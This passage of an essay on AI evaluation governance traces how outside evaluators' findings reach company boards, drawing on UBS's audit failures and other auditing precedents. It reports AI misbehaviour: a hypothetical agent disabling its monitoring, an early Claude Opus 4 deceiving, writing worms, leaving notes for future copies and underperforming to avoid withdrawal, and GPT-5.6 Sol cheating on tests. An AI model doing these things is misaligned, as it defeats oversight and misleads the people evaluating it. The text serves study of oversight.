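The draft then goes to the developer's technical contact, perhaps the engineer who arranged the evaluator's access. A contact who is busy with the launch can delay the finding by not opening the draft. A conscientious contact may keep the finding from the board more completely by fixing the immediate problem. For example, the engineer may change the agent's permissions so that it can no longer reach the monitoring software, then close the matter as a fixed bug. The agent is now safer, but nobody senior learns that a safeguard failed, and nobody asks whether the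 agent could find another way around it.

If the finding survives, the developer's engineers check the draft for errors. They show that the test environment was broken in two of the nine cases. The evaluator discards both runs, which improves the report and lowers the rate from 15% to 12%, or seven cases in 58. In the same list of corrections, the engineers ask the evaluator to replace "disabled monitoring" with "unexpected interaction with logging tools", which would change the meaning. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies comment only at defined points in an audit, and that their comments be recorded and included in the final record where appropriate. Readers could then see what the company objected to and how the auditors responded.

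Next, security staff and lawyers remove the name of the monitoring software and the commands the agent used. This is sensible in a public report, since an attacker could use those details. The redactions do harm when managers send directors the same version because the lawyers have already cleared it. The directors then read that the agent did something in 12% of runs, but not what it did. A slow legal review can also delay the finding until after the launch date.

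The evaluator's finding that the agent can switch off the monitoring is now one of perhaps thirty test results that the risk team must summarize in two pages for the board committee. The team may report each risk as it stands after safeguards, which is convenient and often reasonable. But if the team counts monitoring as a safeguard, it will rate the risk of harmful behavior as low because of the same monitoring that the evaluator found the agent can switch off.

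The executive who decides on the release reads the summary, asks the head of engineering about the one odd finding, and hears that the team has fixed the problem. The executive could delay the release for a retest, or decide that the matter is too technical for directors. An executive who controls the risk committee's agenda can schedule the item for the next quarterly meeting, after the release.

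The committee may also note the finding without acting on it, because directors have two pages to read and forty minutes for the whole release. If they ask for the evaluator's original report, they can undo most of the changes made to the finding before it reached them. Nobody in this example has lied, and several people have improved the product or the report.

### The audit at UBS

At UBS before the financial crisis, warnings weakened in much the same way. The bank's traders bundled American mortgage securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and divided these into slices. They sold some to investors and kept the safest, called "super senior", which had top credit ratings and paid little interest. By the start of the crisis, UBS held about $50 billion of these slices. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a public report by the bank's supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, identifies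 them as the largest source of loss. They accounted for about $21.7 billion of the $42.8 billion that UBS wrote off in 2007 and the first half of 2008.

UBS's internal auditors came close to identifying the problem more than once. The audit of the critical trading desk that Arndorfer and Minto describe found weak controls, but the report took several months to validate and finalize. When the group's risk subcommittee discussed losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund inside the bank, the auditors pointed out that a top-rated CDO slice can become unsafe much faster than a top-rated company bond, because losses in a falling market can quickly wipe out the slices beneath it. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The subcommittee did ask for an in-depth review of whether the investment bank faced the same risks as the hedge fund, but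 the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

After UBS closed the hedge fund in May 2007, the bank's internal auditors criticized the fund's risk measurement and reporting, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on Risk.net. Their results, presented in June, also covered the investment bank. Ethos (2008), a Swiss shareholder group pressing for a special audit, quoted UBS's admission that these results had called for improvements in "analyzing, measuring and reporting risks inherent in sub-prime related activities". But the chairman and chief executive first got a comprehensive view of the bank's exposure on 6 August, at least five weeks later, according to the finance magazine *CFO*, and by then they could do little about it.

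It is hard to know how much difference the audit's delay made. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that before the crisis the internal auditors had not warned of the risks of subprime securities in any of their many investigations of the investment bank. This seems to conflict with the June results. Both can be true if the auditors saw that the bank measured and valued these securities badly but did not realize how much it could lose on them. In that case, top management would have learned from a punctual report about poor controls, but not about a possible loss of $20 billion. Still, even that narrower warning might have stopped the bank's super senior holdings from growing, because the bank was adding to them in the second quarter of 2007 and managers were considering asking for higher limits.

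The auditors had also repeatedly warned about how the investment bank approved new business. Staff approved CDO deals one at a time and late in the process. For one type of hedge, they started the approval process only after the bank already held the slices the hedge was meant to protect. The Commission thought that a broader review of this business might have led to a cap on its total size. A director who reads that an approval process needs strengthening can't tell that the bank is accumulating $50 billion of one kind of asset without a cap. An AI evaluator who writes only that "monitoring coverage is incomplete" leaves directors with the same difficulty, so the evaluator also needs to explain what could happen as a result.

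UBS's risk reports hid its subprime exposure in the same way as the risk team's summary in the example. They showed senior managers only what remained of each position after subtracting hedges, so a position that the bank considered fully hedged did not appear, even when the hedge covered only the first 2–4% of losses. No report gave management a concise total of the bank's subprime positions.

Senior managers at UBS asked about the weakening American housing market in September 2006, CFO reports, but the investment bankers assured them that all was well. Rupert Jolley, the managing director who led the bank's internal investigation, thought people had given such assurances in good faith. "The culture of the bank was to rely upon each other's word," he said. Subprime exposure also got less attention than other business at group-level meetings, while loans to heavily indebted companies got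 plenty.

Much of this history comes from UBS itself. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal audit department wrote its report to the supervisor, with help from outside lawyers and accountants, so the internal auditors helped write the account of their own performance. The Commission relied partly on that account, but it also made its own inquiries, interviewed the people responsible, and confirmed the causes UBS had identified.

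UBS's auditors worked for the bank and could speak at a group risk meeting. An outside evaluator with a similar warning about an AI model would not normally attend such a meeting, so they would depend even more on others to pass the warning on.

### Shorter routes in finance

In July 2008, UBS abolished its chairman's office, a small group at the head of the board, and replaced it with board committees, including a risk committee made up entirely of independent directors. Banks and their supervisors also use several arrangements that let a finding reach the board through fewer people.

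The simplest route is for the evaluator to report directly to the board. A bank's chief internal auditor does this and can reach any director without a manager's permission. A frontier developer could give an outside evaluator much the same access by naming the chair of the board's safety committee in the contract as a recipient of its findings. In the example, the engineer could still repair the agent's permissions and point out the two broken runs, but closing a bug report would no longer end the matter.

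With a direct line from the evaluator, directors may see mistakes that the company would have caught. The evaluator could reduce this risk by sending the chair a one-page notice immediately and a full report after, say, ten business days of corrections. The notice might matter more than the direct line. UBS's auditors already had access to senior people but had not finished their report. A duty to give notice of a serious weakness before the report was finished would have addressed that delay.

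Boards already meet with internal auditors without management present, and these meetings give directors information that no one would put in a report. An outside evaluator could use such a meeting to tell the committee that someone had asked for the words "disabled monitoring" to be removed from a report, or that the company had never answered a request for certain logs. Directors could ask what the evaluator would have examined with another month. The meetings should take place on a fixed schedule, because if an evaluator has to ask for one, managers will take the request as an accusation and the evaluator will ask only in emergencies. The committee should also let managers reply afterwards, since the evaluator may be wrong.

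Both arrangements rely on directors who want to act. Banking has two others that bring in the supervisor.

International standard-setters have encouraged the most important banks to hold three-way meetings of the external auditor, the supervisor and the chair of the bank's audit committee. With all three in the room, the chair can't easily tell the supervisor that the auditor is satisfied when the auditor isn't. The chair also knows that the supervisor has heard any warning the auditor gives and may ask about it later, which makes the warning harder to set aside.

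The EU could try this with AI. An evaluator, the chair of the developer's safety committee and an official from the AI Office could meet a week or two before a launch, so that the office would not have to wait for the developer's report. The United States has no AI supervisor to attend such a meeting. Three-way meetings might also make people more guarded. An evaluator hoping for another contract may say less in front of a regulator, and a chair who fears an investigation may bring a lawyer.

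Arndorfer and Minto describe the other arrangement, the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's 15-day rule. It requires a bank to tell its supervisor about any violation that its auditor has reported to it in writing. The auditor does not breach confidentiality, because it writes only to the bank. A bank that ignores the letter risks being caught, because the auditor has a copy that examiners may find later.

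If the evaluator in the example gave written notice on the day it found the problem, three weeks before launch, a regulator would learn of it at least six days before launch under a 15-day rule. But the bank rule covers violations, and an agent that switches off its monitoring may not have caused one. There might be a violation if the developer had promised effective monitoring in its published safety framework, since Illinois and New York penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks. A rule for AI would work better if it covered any finding that undermines a safeguard the release depends on.

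The 15 days also start only when the bank receives something in writing. A manager who wants more time therefore has a reason to ask the auditor to discuss findings before writing them down. Requiring auditors to put serious findings in writing by a set date would mostly close this loophole.

Bringing in a supervisor helps only if the supervisor recognizes the danger. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission admitted that the responsible authorities had also failed to see the risks of subprime mortgages in time. If UBS's auditors had written to the Commission about weak valuations in spring 2007, its staff might have drawn the same mild conclusions as the bank.

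### The top bodies at three developers

In September 2024, OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body with the authority to delay a release, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation when the company restructured in October 2025. Under the 2024 terms, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The briefing could include an outside evaluator's full report or only one slide about it, and the leaders who prepare it may also want to launch the model.

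Transluce reaches directors more directly because it reports its complete findings to a committee of the Foundation's board. If it found an agent that disabled its monitoring, the directors would learn about it in Transluce's own words. They would still need to receive the report before the company made its decision.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since revised, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decided whether a model could go ahead. If they decided to proceed, they first had to share that decision, the internal report on the model's capabilities and any external feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees elect members of the board.

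Sharing external feedback with directors is better than giving them only a briefing, because they can compare the outsider's opinion with management's conclusion. The trust adds a second group of readers who don't run the company. But directors and trustees receive the feedback together with a decision the chief executive has already made. To act on a warning, they would have to press the chief executive to reverse that decision, which is harder than asking questions beforehand.

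Evaluators are further removed from directors at Google DeepMind. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review how the company responds when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. These councils consist of the company's own leaders and specialists, so they resemble the second line of defense more than a board. The directors who could overrule Google DeepMind's managers sit on the board of its parent company, Alphabet, so a finding that reaches one of the councils must still go through at least one more step to reach them.

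These policies mainly concern what company leaders pass up to the board. Giving evaluators the right to appear before the directors would be stronger, and a developer could do it with one sentence in a contract. A director could then ask an evaluator in person why the rate fell from 15% to 12%, and whether the evaluator thinks the fix will work. The White House accord gives external auditors a board committee to report to, but Stan reports that the six companies have committed only to "aim" to hold a committee meeting by 31 January 2027.

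### Full reports for directors who aren't specialists

Brundage and colleagues propose that the board and relevant executives receive an auditor's full, unredacted report, as is standard in other industries. In some cases, regulators would get it too. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary the auditor had certified as fair. If the auditor and the company disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator or a standards body would settle it.

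The proposal distinguishes what the public may read from what directors may read, which companies can easily confuse. A company can reasonably keep trade secrets out of a public report, but secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them from the people who oversee the company. METR's private reports to four companies in early 2026 contained more than the public version. But a report addressed to a company may go no further than the staff who arranged the work, so the contract should name the directors as recipients.

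Some details may be too dangerous to circulate even among directors. A report on biological risks might contain test questions and answers that would help someone make a weapon. The auditor could put these in a separate annex for one or two people with suitable training and security clearance, and still tell the whole committee what the tests showed and what the annex contains.

A more serious objection is that directors may not understand what they receive. Few people can judge whether a 12% rate in 58 artificial tasks predicts anything about ordinary use. A committee that gets eighty technical pages may ask the executive in the room to explain them, and so end up with management's summary after all. The company could then truthfully claim that its directors had seen everything. Banks had this problem with far more familiar risks. Arndorfer and Minto cite a 2010 European Commission paper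 that criticized board-level risk management for lacking expertise, authority and up-to-date information.

UBS's experience supports only part of the objection. The bank had plenty of specialists, but they misjudged the risk because they trusted the credit ratings. Top management lacked a fairly simple number, the total amount of American mortgage debt the bank held before subtracting hedges, which was 173.8 billion Swiss francs in August 2007. A director with no training in CDOs could have asked for it. Similarly, a director who can't program can ask how dangerous the coding agent would be if the monitoring failed.

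The form of the report can also help. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state what the auditor examined and left out, how much confidence the work supports, what the auditor concluded and why, and what the company should do about any problems. A director who can't follow the statistics can still learn from the first page that the evaluator never saw the monitoring logs. The committee could also pay for its own technical adviser who doesn't report to the executive in charge of the release. This would cost very little compared with training a frontier model.

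But expertise doesn't make directors act. An accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee, and the company still collapsed. To guard against inattention, a committee can record each serious finding in its minutes, note who must deal with it and by when, and keep the finding open until the evaluator has tested the fix. The date matters as much as the name. UBS's risk subcommittee asked for the right review, but the results came after the crisis had begun.

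## When developers and external evaluators disagree about risk

Even when a finding reaches the board on time and in the evaluator's own words, the developer's staff may still think it is wrong. The directors then need to know what the disagreement is about, because a dispute over a broken test calls for a different remedy than a dispute over a launch date.

### Four kinds of disagreement

In the case of the coding agent that switched off its monitoring in nine of 60 tasks, the developer and the evaluator might disagree about the facts, such as whether the test environment was broken in two of the nine. Or they might agree on the facts but disagree on the scoring. The agent did nothing harmful once the monitoring was off, so the developer could call those runs successes with an untidy method, while the evaluator called them failures.

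The developer and evaluator might also agree that the failure rate is 12% but disagree about what it implies for risk, because the tasks were artificial and customers may never set up anything like them. Or they might agree that the risk is real but disagree about what to do, with the evaluator wanting a delay and the developer wanting to release the agent on time with narrower permissions.

Developers and external evaluators can usually settle disagreements about what happened in a test by checking the logs. Logs can't establish which scoring rule is right, but the two sides can agree on a rule before the test or report the result under several. They may still disagree about what the result implies, because that depends on judgments about situations nobody has tested. They may also disagree about what to do, which depends partly on how much risk is acceptable, and knowing exactly how often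 an agent misbehaves gives an evaluator no special authority on that question.

Real disputes mix these questions, sometimes because it suits one side. A developer whose real objection is to the delay can criticize the test as unrealistic, and an evaluator who is worried about a release can present a debatable scoring rule as a plain measurement.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, and published Apollo's summary in the system card, the safety report released with the model. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forge legal documents or leave hidden notes for future copies of itself.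 It could also deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

Apollo did not think the model could cause a catastrophe this way, and judged that all of these attempts would probably have failed in practice. But the model deceived people so often when deception would help it reach its goal that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

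Anthropic accepted most of the facts but disputed some of what they implied. Its own staff had seen similar behavior, and it called the increase over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning". It attributed the results largely to a flaw it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran the tests. The flaw made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used ordinary instructions. Details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." also made the scenarios artificial.

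These are fair points about how the model would behave in normal use, but they are a weaker answer to the worry that some customers will give it reckless instructions.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released a later version of the model instead of the one Apollo had tested, so it never openly overrode Apollo's advice. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on its own tests of similar scenarios, which led it to believe that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Anthropic may well have been right, but rerunning Apollo's tests should have taken much less work than designing them, and would have given outsiders a reason to believe the fix worked.

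It is hard to tell how much difference Apollo made, since Anthropic already knew about the problem and would presumably have worked on it anyway. The clearest effect was on what the public knew. Fortune (2025) found the advice in the system card and reported it two days after the launch. Anthropic had chosen to publish it when Google and OpenAI were facing criticism for late or missing reports on their latest models.

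### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time, rather than how long the model can run (eWEEK, 2026).

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

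| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the test can measure reliably |

Each of these scoring rules is defensible. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do within the task's rules, which is what most customers want to know. Counting it as success may come closer to what a model could do if it ignored its instructions, although a trick that defeats a test may be useless on a real job. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, even though it seems neutral. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

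METR published three estimates of Sol's time horizon and called none of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour estimate put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A company that wanted its model to look safe could have quoted that estimate, while a critic could have quoted the 270-hour one.

METR calculated all three figures itself and describes no dispute with OpenAI about them. Because its own test had not produced a usable number, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to judge the risk. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

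If OpenAI and METR had disagreed, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on its non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR made no changes that it considered problematic. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, 13 days after METR published its results, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*.

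METR's interpretation of the cheating is more debatable than its scoring. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, and according to R&D World, OpenAI's system card acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company that catches a model cheating and hiding it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. Another reader could conclude from the same incidents that OpenAI's training produces models that cheat and hide it.

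METR also warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a clean result could mean that a model has stopped misbehaving or that it is misbehaving undetected, and an evaluator can't determine which by running more tests on the finished model. METR thinks that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

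### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk. METR has generally agreed with the main conclusion while criticizing the reasoning.

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports that conclusion. METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and raised no critical ones, which would have meant disagreeing with the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had six significant and 17 minor objections. The published version had three significant and nine minor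 ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime.

One of the revisions corrected Anthropic's initial statement to METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic and METR still disagreed about what this implied. METR thought the model might be able to pursue a bad goal without ever writing it down, though it considered this unlikely.

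In February 2026 Anthropic produced a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, and makes two major objections. The model may have recognized that it was being tested, which would make its good behavior in Anthropic's tests less informative, and Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

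For that limit, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the surrounding tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher within that time. METR worried that the follow-up might have pushed people to change their answers, although it had seen only summaries and had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

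METR revisited the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers a separate Anthropic report on automated research and development (R&D). According to the review, Anthropic now disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different one, but METR objected to counting the missing answer as a no. The form was also too crude for its purpose, because its lowest option, "Unlikely", covered any chance below 50%. A researcher who put the chance at 40% would tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%.

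METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also relied on its own test results and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That record of public use is good evidence, but it exists only after a release. A reviewer with the same report on the day before launch would not have had it, and might well have disagreed.

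The reviews also show that an evaluator's objections can be mistaken or premature. METR dropped several after hearing private explanations from Anthropic. One of METR's concerns was a test in which Opus 4.6 was unusually good at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic replied that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but also slightly more worried about the other experiments in the report.

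### A disputed early-warning threshold

In November 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed about an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a developer meets this threshold when AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

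METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the automated R&D threshold, while Anthropic's filing to go public, as Cotra quotes it, said only that the company "may imminently meet" it.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to establish whether the true figure is above or below two, and the estimate depends on the period chosen for comparison. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, gave the personal view that Anthropic appeared to have already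 crossed the twofold threshold.

Early-warning thresholds are meant to prompt action early, so a plausible case that a developer has crossed one is a good reason to act as if it had. The opposing argument is that people stop responding to warnings if every uncertain estimate triggers one. The developer's safety policy could settle this in advance by stating how confident the developer must be that it has *not* crossed the threshold.

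Anthropic also writes the threshold for automated AI research, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version among the changes since the previous report. Thresholds need revising as models improve and old tests become too easy, but an evaluator is in a weak position if the company can change the threshold while the two disagree about whether a model has crossed it.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it.

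### How these cases ended

| Case | Who had the last word | Did the public learn of it? | Did the release change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Yes, from Anthropic at launch | Anthropic released a later version, without results from Apollo's tests |
| Scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR on the scores, OpenAI on the release | Yes, before the release | No known change |
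| METR's reviews of reports on Opus 4 and 4.6 | METR on its criticisms, subject in 2026 to Anthropic's veto | Yes, from METR | No; the models were already public, but Anthropic revised its reports |
| The threshold for automated research | Anthropic | Yes, but without most of the key evidence | METR's review came nearly four months after the date it covers |

In each of these cases, the developer made the final decision about release. The cases probably make outsiders look more successful than they usually are, because the public hears about a dispute only if the developer reveals it or lets the evaluator do so. Disputes with government institutes may be especially hard to see, because the institutes usually share their results only with the developer. A developer could delay a model because of an institute's warning, or ignore the warning, without anyone else finding out.

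### A qualified opinion

Financial auditors have standard ways to record a disagreement. A clean opinion means the accounts are fair, a qualified opinion means they are fair except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means they are not fair. If the auditor can't get enough evidence to judge, it issues a disclaimer.

An AI auditor could use the same categories of opinion as a financial auditor. METR's verdict on Sol's time horizon was in effect a disclaimer of opinion. Its review of Anthropic's automated-research report shows why the auditor's contract has to specify the question. METR could have given a clean opinion if asked whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but it would have had to at least qualify its opinion if asked whether the report proved that the model wasn't.

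This method suits disagreements about what the evidence supports. Directors without technical training can understand the words "except for". But limiting opinions to a few fixed categories raises the stakes. Managers will fight harder over a qualified opinion than over a criticism deep in the report, and an auditor who hopes to keep the client has a reason to classify a serious problem as minor. Without an agreed standard for AI safety, an auditor will also struggle to show that the problem deserved a qualification.

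### A published dissent

An evaluator that is free to publish can explain why it disagrees. This takes little effort and lets other experts join the argument, but it works poorly when the developer redacts the evaluator's reasons, as in the dispute over Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's 2026 reviews, including *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it redacted nothing from that review and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the reviews of the February reports, Anthropic let METR announce that the work was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. Allowing such an announcement places little burden on a developer and meaningfully protects the evaluator. The terms of METR's four-company pilot lacked this protection because they let a company leave unnoticed.

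Disagreement is harder to detect when the developer and the evaluator agree on a shared text. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation for the system card, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR would presumably have refused to approve something it thought false, but readers can't see what the draft said. The arrangements may be improving. Three weeks later, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its own risk assessments.

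An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill knows while drafting that it may not be invited back if it embarrasses the developer. The developer, in turn, risks a mistaken dissent spreading before anyone corrects it. For its 2026 reviews of the February reports, METR dealt with this by writing two versions, one about the report as it first received it and another that took Anthropic's changes into account. METR (2026) recommends that readers of the automated-research review use the original version. Publishing both shows what the evaluator first objected to and what the company then fixed, but it takes time. The automated-research review took about two months, too long to help a board with a launch in three weeks.

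### A duty to adopt the advice or explain why not

Under this rule, a developer that rejected an evaluator's advice would have to explain why in writing before the release. The EU Code of Practice comes close, since signatories file a report on each model. But the AI Office may not receive that report until the model goes on sale, and the public may never see the explanation.

Anthropic's reply to Apollo is an example of a good explanation, because Anthropic gave specific reasons and admitted that it lacked results for the final model. The reply would have been more convincing if Apollo had had a right to respond, since Apollo could then have accepted the reasons or asked for a few days with the new version.

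Most companies that disagree with an evaluator would be tempted to write that they considered the advice carefully and decided the benefits outweighed the risks. A rule could make that response harder to give by requiring the developer to say whether it disputes the facts, the scoring, the implications or the recommended action. A company that accepts the finding but thinks a delay would cost too much would then have to say so, instead of objecting that the test was artificial.

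A duty to explain why it rejected a recommendation is easy for a developer to meet when it has a good reason, though a detailed explanation may expose a weakness that attackers could use. The duty can also make the advice worse, because an evaluator that knows each recommendation will start a formal dispute may make fewer of them, or word them so vaguely that no developer would bother to reject them.

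### Referral to the board or a regulator

Disagreements about what to do should go to people with the authority to accept or refuse a risk, which inside the company means the directors. They can decide whether to delay a launch until someone works out how to score a model that cheated, though they are badly placed to work that out themselves. They also have to use their powers. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

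If the board sides with management, a regulator can act, provided it has the legal power and enough specialists to understand the dispute. The European Commission has the legal power, but the United States has no federal AI supervisor to which an evaluator can appeal. Referring a dispute to a regulator can also damage the evaluator's work, because engineers may speak less freely to someone who might report what they say.

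The biggest drawback is delay, especially when the evaluator turns out to be wrong, and delay can also reduce safety. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 substantially safer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. If a mistaken finding had held up Sonnet 4 for a month, customers would have spent that month using Sonnet 3.7.

A time limit on pauses would contain the damage. For example, a serious objection could pause a release for ten business days, after which the developer could go ahead unless the board or a regulator extended the pause. The ten days should start only when the developer has handed over the logs that the evaluator needs. Otherwise the developer could use up the pause by handing them over slowly.

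### A second evaluator

A second evaluator can repeat the disputed test or try a different one. This works best when the disagreement is about facts or scoring. With Sol, for instance, another group's tasks might have been harder to cheat on, and OpenAI would have learned more from them than from a fourth way of scoring METR's tasks. A second evaluator can also build on another's work. While reviewing Anthropic's 2025 report, METR had permission to talk to Apollo about what Apollo had seen in the early version of Opus 4.

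If a second evaluator is brought in, the developer has to pay for more staff time and show its secrets to more people. Few organizations can do the work, and they are not interchangeable. Anthropic works with SecureBio and Accenture, for example, but a group chosen for its knowledge of biology may not be able to judge a dispute about deception. A developer might also keep asking evaluators until one agrees with it. To prevent that, the developer and the first evaluator could name the second evaluator before any dispute arises and agree to publish both results.

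A second evaluator of the coding agent might need only a few days to repair the two broken environments and rerun all 60 tasks. The rerun would settle how often the agent switches off its monitoring, but the directors would still have to decide whether that rate was low enough to keep the launch date.

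## Who chooses and pays the outside checker

Under the White House accord, the Illinois audit law and the EU Code of Practice, the developer picks its own outside checker and can pick a different one next time. It can therefore look for an agreeable evaluator before the first test, not only after a dispute.

### Pressure without a bribe

Suppose three firms could test the coding agent that switches off its monitoring. One always checks whether an agent can interfere with its monitoring, and the other two check this only if the client asks. If the developer hires one of those two, perhaps because it is cheaper, the problem may go unnoticed even though nobody has lied. If other developers choose the same way, the thorough firm loses work until it shrinks or starts asking clients what to test.

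The hope of repeat work can also lead an evaluator to soften a report, perhaps while sincerely thinking the milder wording is fairer. Brundage and colleagues want contracts to forbid tying an auditor's fee to its conclusions, but they consider this insufficient because the auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favorable report.

Other fields provide good evidence of this pressure. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies showing that car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and tend not to return to stations that fail their cars. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Fees for other services can also compromise an auditor, as consulting fees from Enron compromised Arthur Andersen.

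Raji and colleagues found similar problems in audits of AI hiring software. One vendor, Pymetrics, helped frame its auditors' questions. Another, HireVue, controlled the scope of its audit and the publicity about the results, and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different terms can make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Among other safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

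But the factories could still shop around for an auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the factories to a reformed system and left the rest under the old one.

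Under the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. Engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same pipe or chimney. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

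Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and measured pollution in both groups.

| Late in the second year | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust and soot readings that fell just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
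| Excess of auditors' "within the limit" readings over back-checkers', all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

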